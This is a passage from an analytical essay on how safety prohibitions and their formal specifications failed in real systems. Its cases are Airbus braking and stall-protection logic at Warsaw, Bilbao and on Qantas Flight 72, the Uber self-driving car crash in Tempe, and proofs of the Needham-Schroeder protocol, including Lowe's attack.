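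The crew had no way to override these conditions. Their purpose was to enforce a prohibition: never deploy these devices in flight. It is hard to quarrel with that. On 26 May 1991 a reverser on the left engine of Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767, deployed while the aircraft was climbing away from Bangkok, although the pilots had not commanded it. The aircraft went out of control and broke up, and all 223 people on board died. Lufthansa's A320 dated from 1990, so its rule was not a response to that crash, but the crash shows what the rule was for. Regulators kept working on the danger, and the FAA's *Criteria for Assessing Transport Turbojet Fleet Thrust Reverser System Safety* (1994) applied to jet transports in general. (The FAA is the US Federal Aviation Administration.)

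Letting pilots override the lock would also have carried a risk. In 2002 a Luxair Fokker 50 crashed on its approach to Luxembourg after its propellers went into reverse in the air, killing 20 of the 22 people on board.

### The rule, step by step

Let "flight" be true when the aircraft is in the air, and "deployed" be true when the spoilers are out. The intended prohibition R is that in every state of every run:

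¬(flight ∧ deployed)

R is a safety property. The computer, however, has no direct access to "flight". It has signals from the landing gear, from which the designers built a substitute. Write C for a compressed shock absorber and W for a wheel speed above 72 knots, on the left or right leg:

ground = (C_left ∧ C_right) ∨ (W_left ∧ W_right)

The specification M of the machine is then:

deployed ⇒ ground

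To get from M to R, the designers need an environment assumption, E₁, which is that the signals never indicate the ground while the aircraft is in the air:

ground ⇒ ¬flight

If the spoilers are out, then "ground" is true by M, so the aircraft is not in flight by E₁. E₁ and M together therefore imply R, as Zave and Jackson's condition requires. The same argument works for the reversers, using only the first half of the definition of "ground".

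At Warsaw M, E₁ and R all held. No spoiler or reverser deployed in the air, and an engineer who had proved R beforehand would have had a correct proof of a true statement. Stopping the aircraft depended on a different assumption, E₂, that an aircraft on the ground soon produces the right signals:

¬flight ⇒ ground, within a second or so

E₂ was false that evening. The proof of R doesn't use E₂, so checking the proof, however carefully, would not have exposed the problem.

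The error was therefore in the predicate. The designers meant "never deploy in flight", but the computers enforced "never deploy unless both legs carry enough weight or both sets of wheels are turning fast enough". The second rule forbids everything the first does, and it also forbids deployment in some runs where the aircraft is on the ground and needs to stop. This was a conservative over-approximation. As advocates of that approach want, it erred towards "in flight" whenever the evidence was unclear. But an aircraft that has landed at 170 knots on a runway of fixed length cannot safely wait for better evidence.

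### Why a wet runway and a crosswind defeated both signals

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), Clive Leyman, an aeronautical engineer who had worked with Airbus, reconstructed the forces on the aircraft. He estimated some of the parameters from experience, but in his model the aircraft slowed to 70 knots at 2,828 metres, close to the actual 2,830.

The aircraft weighed nearly 59 tonnes. When the nose wheel came down, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still lifting 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 on each side. With one wing low, the left leg took longer still to reach 6.3 tonnes, but Leyman calculated that the signal would have come about four seconds late even with the wings level.

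The alternative signal, wheel speed, should have covered such a case. But about three millimetres of water lay on the runway, and lightly loaded, worn tyres tend to aquaplane on standing water, skimming over it without spinning up. Either signal is enough to establish "ground", but the two are not independent. In a fast landing on a flooded runway, the extra lift that keeps the shock absorbers from compressing also keeps the tyres from gripping. Deploying the spoilers would have put weight on the wheels, but they could not deploy until the wheels were already bearing weight.

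E₂ also depended on the speed of the landing. Leyman calculated that the logic works up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots and made the assumption fairly safe. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, and the remaining margin of 3 knots made the assumption fragile in winds that could reach 30 knots.

The crew's manual did not make the substitution obvious either. It stated that armed spoilers extend at main landing gear touchdown, and a pilot who had just felt the wheels touch could reasonably think that the condition had been met. As a remedy, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin rewrote the manual's description in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* as diagrams of states and transitions that translate into Lamport's logic TLA. His method requires engineers to list every variable and,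 for each one that represents a condition in the world, add a second variable with the prefix "sensed-". "Touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" then become separate variables, and engineers have to consider what happens when they disagree. Ladkin found eight variables in the braking description that needed a sensed counterpart, including "in-flight?". The method takes little effort and would probably have exposed E₂ as an assumption, but it would not have shown that E₂ was false, because that required knowledge of tyres and lift.

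The rule's contribution to the accident is less clear. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because they landed fast with a strong tailwind when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It treated the braking logic as an influence on the crew's actions. In Leyman's model, removing only the delay would have stopped the aircraft 2,745 metres along the runway, 55 metres before the end. Leyman's text gives 2,510 metres, but that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. Keeping to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual would have stopped the aircraft at about 2,225 metres with the original logic. So changing any one of several things, including the rule, would probably have prevented the overrun.

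Both accidents are evidence that a prohibition can be wrong. Neither involved a failed proof, since nobody had formally verified the A320's braking logic or the self-driving car in the Tempe crash. The short proof above shows that verifying R would not have helped at Warsaw.

### What Airbus changed

The Main Commission recommended that Airbus look into letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the signals. The authorities later required a more limited change, which left the conditions for the reversers as they were. The French regulator Direction Generale de l'Aviation Civile's directive *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) gave airlines 12 months to activate a function that raises the spoilers partway when only one main leg is under compression. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes*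 (1998) required the same in the United States, at an estimated cost of $1,020 per aircraft. Neither directive mentions Warsaw, but both give delayed braking in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways as the reason for the change.

The change dropped the requirement that both legs agree. One leg is weaker evidence of a landing, because an aircraft can touch one set of wheels and lift off again, or one sensor can be faulty. To limit the damage from such an error, the designers made the spoilers rise only partway, and only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust on at least one engine, with the other at idle, according to a 2010 issue of Airbus' safety magazine, *Safety First*. This seems a sensible compromise, because the new rule allows only a small loss of lift on a small amount of evidence, whereas the original treated "in flight" as all or nothing.

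The same issue describes the opposite error. If a pilot landed with the engines still producing thrust, the aircraft could bounce. If the pilot then pulled the thrust levers back within three seconds of the first touchdown, the spoilers opened fully in mid-air, and the aircraft dropped from a height of 5 to 15 feet. Airbus identified spoilers opening during a bounce as the root cause of 15% to 20% of hard landings, but did not blame the 1990s change for them. The rule was therefore too weak as well as too strict, because it allowed the spoilers to open in the air, which it was meant to prevent.

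To reduce bouncing, Airbus made the spoilers rise partway at the first touchdown, even with some thrust still on. In simulations of about a dozen such landings, this cut the average load at the second impact from about 3.2 g to 1.7 g. Airbus was still adjusting the conditions for deploying the spoilers more than 16 years after Warsaw.

### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

The self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. On the evening of 18 March 2018 it was travelling at about 44 mph. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's own data to reconstruct what happened next in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving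 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its perception software, which relied on machine learning, classified each object and then predicted the object's path from its class and past positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
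| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the possible goals for pedestrians.

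At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system classified the situation as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a video on a phone and looking down for most of the last six seconds, turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

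The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### The suppression rule as a prohibition

Uber's engineers had introduced the one-second pause because they were concerned about false alarms, in which the system would brake violently for a danger that wasn't there. The concern was reasonable, since a car that stops suddenly in traffic can be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test vehicle, though the NTSB does not attribute these to needless braking.

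The engineers' aim amounts to a prohibition, "the car never brakes hard for a danger that isn't real":

hard braking ⇒ real danger

"Real danger" is a condition in the world, and the software needed something it could compute. It used persistence:

hard braking ⇒ the emergency has lasted at least one second

This is the same kind of substitution as at Warsaw. The rule is too strict because, when the danger is real, it forbids braking during the first second, when braking would do the most good. It is also too weak for its original purpose, since a false alarm that lasts longer than a second can still make the car brake hard.

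The rule was tolerable only under the environment assumption that an attentive human would brake during the pause. Uber itself made this assumption less likely to hold. Its system did not alert the operator when it began to suppress braking, and a few months before the crash the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

Two further rules restricted the braking. The first limited deceleration to 7 m/s², or 0.71 g, and its rate of change to 5 m/s³. The second was that if braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake as hard as it could just to make the collision less severe.

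The limit on how fast the braking could build up probably mattered as much as the pause. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency. Full permitted braking of 7 m/s², applied instantly, would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But under the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that level from nothing, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. If the engineers had removed the pause but kept the limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, on a rough calculation that allows for it already slowing a little for a turn.

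The rule against braking hard just to soften a crash was a different kind of mistake, because the requirement itself was wrong, rather than a poor substitute for some condition in the world. The system correctly determined that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and the rule then prevented it from braking hard, even though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slow impact than a fast one.

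After the crash, Uber removed the pause, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³, and let the system brake hard to make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms. However, it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and confined its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so these results don't show that the earlier concern about false alarms was mistaken at the old speed.

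### Would "never collide" have been the right rule?

A defender of narrow properties could reply that Uber chose the wrong prohibition, because excessive braking is not people's main fear about self-driving cars. On this view, the rule to prove is "the car never collides with anyone", which is just as short and would have ruled out suppressing the braking.

This rule describes what people want much better, but it can't be proved as it stands, because no car can guarantee it alone. Somebody can run into a stationary car. The engineers could weaken the rule to "the car never causes a collision", but then they would have to define "cause". Or they could keep the simple rule and add environment assumptions about how fast other people move and what they will not do, such as step out from behind a parked van when the car is two metres away.

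They would also need at least three predicates that the software can evaluate before the collision happens:

- "There is a person or object here." Uber's system got this right from 5.6 seconds before impact, although it was wrong about what the object was.
- "It could enter the car's path before the car can stop." The system got this wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact.
- "The car can stop within this distance." This depends on the tyres and the road surface, which is where the A320's logic went wrong.

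The second predicate is the hardest. Ordinary path prediction picks a likely path, but a proof that the car never hits anyone has to cover every path a person could take. Suppose the engineers use a conservative over-approximation by assuming that anyone might start walking towards the car's lane at any moment. A car obeying Uber's original limits needs about 41 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop from 44 mph. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about five metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within about five metres of its lane, which on most city streets includes people on the pavement.

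This rule would have saved the woman in Tempe. At 2.5 seconds before impact the car was still about 48 metres away, so it could have stopped even within its old limits if it had allowed for her continuing to walk. But the same rule would make the car drive very slowly past every bus stop. Relaxing it means deciding which movements are too unlikely to count, and Uber's engineers judged this wrongly when they left out people who cross away from crosswalks. After the crash they added that possibility and made the software keep an object's past positions when its class changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

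Because "never collide" is a safety property, a collision at 5 mph violates it just as irrevocably as one at 39 mph. When a collision is unavoidable, the rule doesn't require the car to slow down. A designer who cared only about this rule could have made Uber's choice not to brake just to soften an impact. The specification also needs a clause about impact speed, and that clause has to require braking rather than only forbid something.

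The best evidence for the narrow approach is the automatic emergency brake that Volvo had already fitted to the XC90. Its one limited job was to detect an imminent collision ahead and brake to prevent or soften it. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result with a real car, which either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

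Uber had disabled Volvo's system whenever its own was driving, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between two sets of commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept both systems running. Engineers from both companies then had to write another rule for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking.

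## Automatic protection against stalling: Bilbao 2001 and Qantas Flight 72

At Warsaw, the A320's computers followed their rule by keeping the spoilers and reversers locked. Another rule is that the wing must never stall, and enforcing it sometimes requires the computers to override the pilots or lower the nose automatically. In 2001, an A320's computers prevented two pilots from raising the nose just before landing at Bilbao. In 2008, the computers of a Qantas A330 flying in calm air pitched it down so abruptly that people without seat belts hit the ceiling.

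A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical angle. Beyond that the wing stalls, meaning the airflow over it breaks up and the lift falls rapidly. The angle of attack differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon because it depends on where the air is coming from. An aircraft that sinks fast with its nose level meets the air from below, so its angle of attack can be high. To recover from a stall, the pilot lowers the nose, and the aircraft loses height.

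Airbus calls these aircraft fly-by-wire, because the pilot's sidestick has no mechanical link to the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Computers read the stick and decide how far to move the elevators. When they judge that a stall is near, they treat the stick as a request for an angle of attack, and however hard the pilot pulls, they allow no more than a fixed maximum. The intended rule is that in every state of every run:

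α ≤ α_max

This property is narrow, with one variable and one threshold, but the computers can't maintain it by doing nothing. When an aircraft flying at 142 knots (73 m/s) enters an updraught of 5 m/s, its angle of attack increases by nearly 4°, even if nobody touches the controls. Paul Ammann's safety kernels could guarantee a rule only by controlling every variable in it, and the flight computers don't control the wind. The system has to use the elevators to reduce the angle of attack, which also lowers the nose. An aircraft can't just stop in flight, as a software agent usually can when a monitor blocks one of its actions.

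### Bilbao: the last five seconds

Iberia Flight 1456 was an A320 with 143 people on board, arriving from Barcelona on the night of 7 February 2001. The pilot flying was a 24-year-old trainee with 423 hours of experience, supervised by a captain with more than 10,000. CIAIAC, Spain's accident investigation agency, reconstructed the landing in *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006).

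With the flaps fully extended for landing, the protection began at 12° and α_max was 15°. The software did not wait for the actual angle to reach 12°, however. It activated the protection when a predicted angle did:

α + f · dα/dt > 12°

The second term is the rate at which the angle is rising, in degrees per second, multiplied by a factor f that depends on the stick. The factor was 0 if the pilots pulled the stick back by less than 5°, 1 if they pulled it back by more than 10°, and rose steadily in between. An angle of 9° rising at 4° per second therefore counted as 13° if they pulled back by more than 10°, but as 9° if they pulled back by less than 5°. Airbus added this term so that the protection would start sooner when a pilot manoeuvred violently. The two sidesticks move independently and the computers add their inputs, so two pilots pulling moderately counted as one pilot pulling hard.

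Shortly before the aircraft descended through 100 feet, an updraught raised its angle of attack to about 10°, and the trainee pushed the stick forward. Then, in the last five seconds:

1. A downdraught suddenly reduced the angle by 5°. Both pilots pulled back, and their combined input soon passed 10°.
2. Another strong updraught made the angle rise quickly again. The predicted angle passed 12°, and the protection activated.
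3. At 80 feet, about four seconds before touchdown, the aircraft met a growing tailwind. It lost 6 knots of airspeed in one second and 3 more over the next three.
4. A warning about the rate of descent sounded twice. Below 50 feet the captain selected full power to abandon the landing, but the idling engines could not respond in time.

Pilots normally raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. On this landing the elevators moved by no more than 3°, and the nose stayed less than 2° above the horizon. The protection also lowers the nose when the aircraft slows, to damp oscillations between height and speed. CIAIAC thought the loss of airspeed could therefore have produced a nose-down command just as the aircraft reached the runway.

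The aircraft landed slightly nose-down, descending at 6 m/s, with a peak load of 4.75 g. The nose gear collapsed, all four main tyres burst, and the aircraft slid to a stop after 1,100 metres. Twenty-five people were injured during the evacuation, one of them seriously. The aircraft, which had flown only 1,149 hours, was beyond economic repair.

The actual angle of attack never exceeded 10°, so the wing had 5° to spare for the flare. To release the protection, the pilots would have had to push the stick forward, which pilots are very reluctant to do when sinking fast towards a runway.

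When Airbus put the recorded stick movements and the reconstructed winds into a simulator, the simulated aircraft behaved just as the real one had. Airbus could not reproduce the accident with older software that lacked the prediction term, which is strong evidence that the rule itself was at fault. CIAIAC found that the cause was the protection activating in a combination of gusts and simultaneous stick inputs that the designers had not considered. The protection had also prevented a gentle flare in turbulence in September 1999, when an A320 touched down short of the runway threshold at Saint John in Canada and hit construction barriers.

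Airbus first told crews to use less flap and fly at least 10 knots faster when landing in gusty conditions, and to abandon the landing if the descent warning sounded below 200 feet. Its new software removed the prediction term from the A320's rule and made the protection easier to release below 200 feet. Airlines had to install it before December 2002. According to FlightGlobal, this was the second time Airbus had modified the protection.

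### Qantas Flight 72: a false angle of 50 degrees

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. One of its three air data units, which process sensor readings for the flight computers, began sending false values. The times below come from the final investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), summarised in its *In-flight upset* (2011).

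| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | Air data unit 1 starts sending false values |
| 04:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 04:40:34 | The flight recorder logs an angle of attack of 50.6°, when the true angle is about 2° |
| 04:42:27 | The aircraft pitches down |
| 04:42:28 | The captain pulls back, with no immediate effect |
| 04:42:29 | The nose is 8.4° below the horizon, and the vertical acceleration reaches −0.8 g |
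| 04:45:08 | The aircraft pitches down again, this time to 3.5° below the horizon |
| 05:32:08 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth |

The captain's stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and 2.8 seconds in the second. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened.

The computers had a procedure for rejecting false readings. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared those sensors with a third:

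1. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle of the three values, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the stray reading lasted more than one second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, after 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2 without first comparing it with the third.

This handled a long error or a single brief one, but it failed when one brief false reading ended and another was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. The computers then averaged a false 50.6° with a true 2.3° and got about 26°, which would mean a severe stall. They moved the elevators 10° nose-down, 4° for the stall protection and 6° for a separate function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angles of attack. A limit on how fast the accepted value could change, meant to smooth out sudden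 errors, then kept the false value high after the bad reading had ended.

The ATSB traced the 1.2-second period to an earlier fix to the procedure. The original procedure, taken from the A320, had no such period. During a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right side of an A340, which shares most of its systems with the A330, were both temporarily wrong and outvoted the correct sensor on the left. Airbus redesigned the procedure to cope with this, and the redesign introduced the gap.

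Airbus had foreseen the hazard in its safety assessment, describing it as a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". It identified only one cause, two air data units failing together, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. It had also considered a single unit whose reading drifted or spiked, and had concluded that the procedure could handle this.

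Airbus wrote the functional requirements in a formal graphical language, which reduced the risk of errors when engineers turned them into software. This didn't prevent the flaw, because the software did what the requirements specified. Engineers could also have tried to prove that no single faulty unit can cause a nose-down command while the true angle is low. A model checker, a program that searches a model's possible runs for a violation, would have found the two spikes if the model had let a faulty unit send any sequence of values. If the model had included only the faults Airbus expected, such as drifts and isolated spikes, the proof would have succeeded and the flaw would have remained. Conservative over-approximation would have been valuable here, since assuming the worst about a broken unit does not by itself restrict what the aircraft can do.

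Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault in December 2008, its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. CAPA (2009), an aviation news and analysis service, reported that by November 2009 Airbus was changing the flight control software. Airbus redesigned how the software processes angle of attack, and the maker of the air data unit made the unit better at detecting such faults.

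### Wrong rule or wrong data

If the computers had received perfect data, the Qantas aircraft would have flown on to Perth, but the Bilbao aircraft would still have hit the runway hard, because its computers responded wrongly to broadly accurate data about the wing. Extra sensors or better cross-checks could therefore have prevented the Qantas injuries, but preventing the Bilbao accident required changing the condition for activating the protection.

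The distinction is somewhat blurred, because the procedure for checking data is also a rule, with the predicate "this reading is valid". The ATSB counted a flaw in this procedure as a cause alongside the faulty unit. The false data did harm on Flight 72 only because the procedure accepted them as valid.

Neither aircraft broke the original rule that the angle of attack, α, must not exceed its maximum, α_max. At Bilbao, α stayed at least 5° below the maximum, and on the Qantas flight it was about 2° when the aircraft first pitched down. All the harm came from enforcing the limit when the aircraft was in no danger of exceeding it. A proof that α never exceeds α_max would have been correct on both flights, but it would not have covered unnecessary nose-down commands.

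The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a deadlier example of automatic nose-down control. The MAX's large engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, produced extra lift at high angles of attack, which made the control column too easy to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing added MCAS to meet certification requirements for handling, including how the force on the column must increase, and not simply to prevent stalls. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. The original version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. False readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Boeing's revised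 version compares two sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling on the column. The data were wrong, as on the Qantas flight, but the original design also gave MCAS too much power to act on them.

### The case for the protection

Nobody can count the stalls that stall protection has prevented, since most would have left no accident to investigate. Airbus pointed out to the ATSB that the A320, A330 and A340 have a lower accident rate than earlier generations of aircraft. But newer aircraft also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from stall protection.

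Individual flights give a better idea of the protection's value. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds and landed on the Hudson River. Near the end of the glide, the aircraft was slow enough for the protection to be active, so the captain could pull the stick fully back without stalling. All 155 people survived. Nobody can know whether the aircraft would have stalled otherwise, because a pilot without the protection might have pulled less.

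In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic, and its computers switched to a backup mode without stall protection. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. On the Qantas flight, the same kind of switch had helped by removing the protection's 4° of nose-down elevator during the second pitch-down, leaving only the 6° from the other function. Making computers quicker to give up the protection when data look doubtful reduces the risk of a false pitch-down but increases the risk of a stall.

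The Qantas flaw caused one known accident in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate the ATSB considered acceptable under the certification rules for a hazard of that severity. Airbus had set a stricter target of less than one such event in a billion hours. At that rate, the chance of even one in 28 million hours would have been about 3%.

### A second prohibition near the ground

An obvious fix for Bilbao is to also prohibit the computers from forcing the nose down, or holding it down, against the pilots near the ground. This new rule would conflict with the rule against stalling if an aircraft really were about to stall at 100 feet and the pilots kept pulling back. The computers would have to lower the nose to prevent the stall, but the new rule would forbid it. The designers have to decide which rule takes priority, because neither rule specifies this.

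At Bilbao the two rules did not conflict, because the pilots could have raised the nose without stalling. Airbus designed its new release condition for such cases. Below 200 feet, the protection could now switch off with the stick between neutral and 8° back, provided the actual angle of attack was more than 2° below the activation threshold. With full flaps, that means an angle below 10°. Keeping the protection on when a stall is close largely avoids the conflict. But the new condition might not have been enough at Bilbao, where the pilots' combined pull on the sticks exceeded 10° and the angle of attack reached about 10°. Removing the prediction term, which corrected the first rule instead of adding a second, was probably the more important change.

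The A330 already had its own height rule, under which stall protection below 500 feet acted only after the angle of attack had exceeded the threshold for two seconds. Since the computers rejected an air data unit after one second of continuous false readings, the Qantas fault could not have triggered the protection below that height. The other nose-down function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. Airbus also simulated false stall commands just above 500 feet, and the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing. The height rule therefore works well against false data, but it also delays the response to a real stall by two seconds, during which an aircraft descending at the Bilbao rate falls 12 metres.

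The passengers on Flight 72 were hurt by the acceleration at 37,000 feet, so a rule about height would not have helped them. The upset stayed within the A330's acceleration limits for normal operation, −1 g to +2.5 g. That range is safe for the airframe, but anyone without a seat belt starts to rise from their seat below 0 g. Forbidding the computers to go below 0 g would protect those passengers but would slow recovery from a real stall.

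## Security protocols proved secure and later broken

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two parties communicate safely over a network they don't trust. Many protocols fit on a few lines, and their requirements are short prohibitions, such as "no outsider ever learns the key". Experts had published formal analyses of both protocols described here before other experts broke them. A lack of rigour therefore doesn't explain these failures, though it might explain those at Warsaw and Tempe, where nobody had formally verified the braking rules.

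A key is a number that a computer uses to encrypt or decrypt messages. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key, which anyone may look up, and a matching secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. A nonce is a number that should be used only once. If Alice sends Bob a new random nonce and gets it back, she knows the reply isn't a recording of an old one.

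A proof also needs an attacker model, which describes what the attacker can do. In the usual model, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, the attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, replay and invent messages, but can't decrypt anything without the right key. A key is secret if the attacker never works it out. Unlike non-interference, this kind of secrecy is a property of single runs.

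### Needham and Schroeder's three messages

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. It lets Alice and Bob each check that they are talking to the other. Four of its seven messages fetch public keys from a server. If Alice and Bob already have each other's keys, three messages remain:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new nonce, N_A, encrypted with Bob's public key.
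2. Bob sends Alice N_A and a new nonce of his own, N_B, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends N_B back to Bob, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob can read N_A in the first message, so when N_A comes back, Alice concludes that Bob is there. Bob reasons likewise about N_B. *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack*, a teaching note from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, gives two requirements. When Bob receives the last message, Alice must really have sent it, and only Alice and Bob may know N_B. Both are easy to restate as things that must never happen.

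Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, analysed the protocol using a logic of what each participant may justifiably believe. Under one rule, if Alice believes only she and Bob know a secret, and she receives an encrypted message containing it that she didn't send, she may conclude that the message came from Bob. If the secret is also new, she may conclude that he sent the message recently. They applied such rules to each message and showed that Alice and Bob end up knowing each other's public keys, and that each believes the other accepts the nonces as their shared secrets.

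The analysis exposed a weakness in the four messages that fetch the keys. Nothing in the server's reply shows that it is recent, so an attacker could replay an old public key whose secret key had leaked. Burrows and colleagues suggested adding timestamps.

But the logic starts from a set of assumed beliefs, and two of these were that N_A and N_B were secrets between Alice and Bob. The analysis therefore assumed that no outsider learns N_B and never proved it. Burrows and colleagues acknowledged that they made no attempt to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", where a principal is any participant. In 1990 Dan Nessett used the logic to prove the security of a protocol that distributed keys in an obviously unsafe way. Burrows and colleagues replied that the logic assumes participants don't give their keys away.

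### Lowe's attack and the one-name repair

Seventeen years after the protocol appeared, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how a dishonest participant, here called Mallory, could defeat it. Mallory is an ordinary user with a public key, and the attack begins when Alice starts a session with Mallory.

| Step | What happens | Who can decrypt the message |
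|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice sends Mallory her name and N_A | Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice, sends Bob Alice's name and N_A | Bob |
| 3 | Bob replies to "Alice" with N_A and N_B, and Mallory intercepts the reply | Alice |
| 4 | Mallory forwards Bob's reply to Alice, unread | Alice |
| 5 | Alice sends N_B to Mallory | Mallory |
| 6 | Mallory, still posing as Alice, sends N_B to Bob | Bob |

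Mallory can't read Bob's reply, but Alice can, and it looks exactly like the reply she expects from Mallory. Alice decrypts it and returns N_B as the protocol requires. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, and Mallory knows both nonces. If Bob is a bank that treats the nonces as proof of identity, Mallory can send an order to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account.

Alice and Bob both followed the protocol. Alice was running it at the time, so the attack did not violate the weaker rule that Bob never finishes a run with Alice's name on it unless Alice has recently been running the protocol. It violated the stronger rule that Alice must have been running it with Bob. In English, both rules could be described as "Bob knows that Alice is there". Lowe later published a precise hierarchy of such requirements.

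Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message, alongside the two nonces. At step 4 Alice receives a message naming Bob when she is expecting one naming Mallory, and she stops. In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), he reported that a model checker, run on a small system, had found the attack on the original protocol and no attack on the repaired one. He then proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size.

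### Who is allowed to be the attacker

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the attacker model is part of E, the environment assumptions. Let M be the protocol and R the rule that Bob never finishes a run apparently with Alice unless Alice was running it with him. There are two candidates for E:

- E₁: the attacker controls the network, but every participant is honest.
- E₂: the attacker controls the network and may also be a participant.

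Under E₁, Lowe's attack can't begin, because Alice never starts a session with anyone dishonest. Under E₂, M doesn't imply R. The requirement was right and the reasoning was valid within its assumptions, but those assumptions excluded the dishonest participant that the attack requires. Trusting every participant may be sensible for a few machines with a single owner, but not for the customers of a bank.

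Assuming a stronger attacker is one of the least restrictive forms of conservative over-approximation. Alice and Bob can do everything with the repaired protocol that they could do before, and the only change is one extra name in a message. By contrast, when Airbus's computers erred on the side of caution, the aircraft lost the ability to brake or flare. Someone still has to decide how strong an attacker to assume, because no protocol survives an attacker who already holds everybody's secret keys.

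The logic's inventors also made a mistake when they tried to improve another protocol, Otway-Rees. Wenbo Mao and Colin Boyd broke the inventors' variant, and Paulson later found an attack on it in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (1998). Paulson was trying to prove guarantees about the protocols, and failing to prove one sometimes led him to an attack.

### WPA2: a key installed twice

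Needham and Schroeder's protocol is a limited test of security proofs, because Burrows and colleagues had assumed the secrecy that Lowe broke. WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi for many years, is a better test because researchers had proved that its key stays secret.

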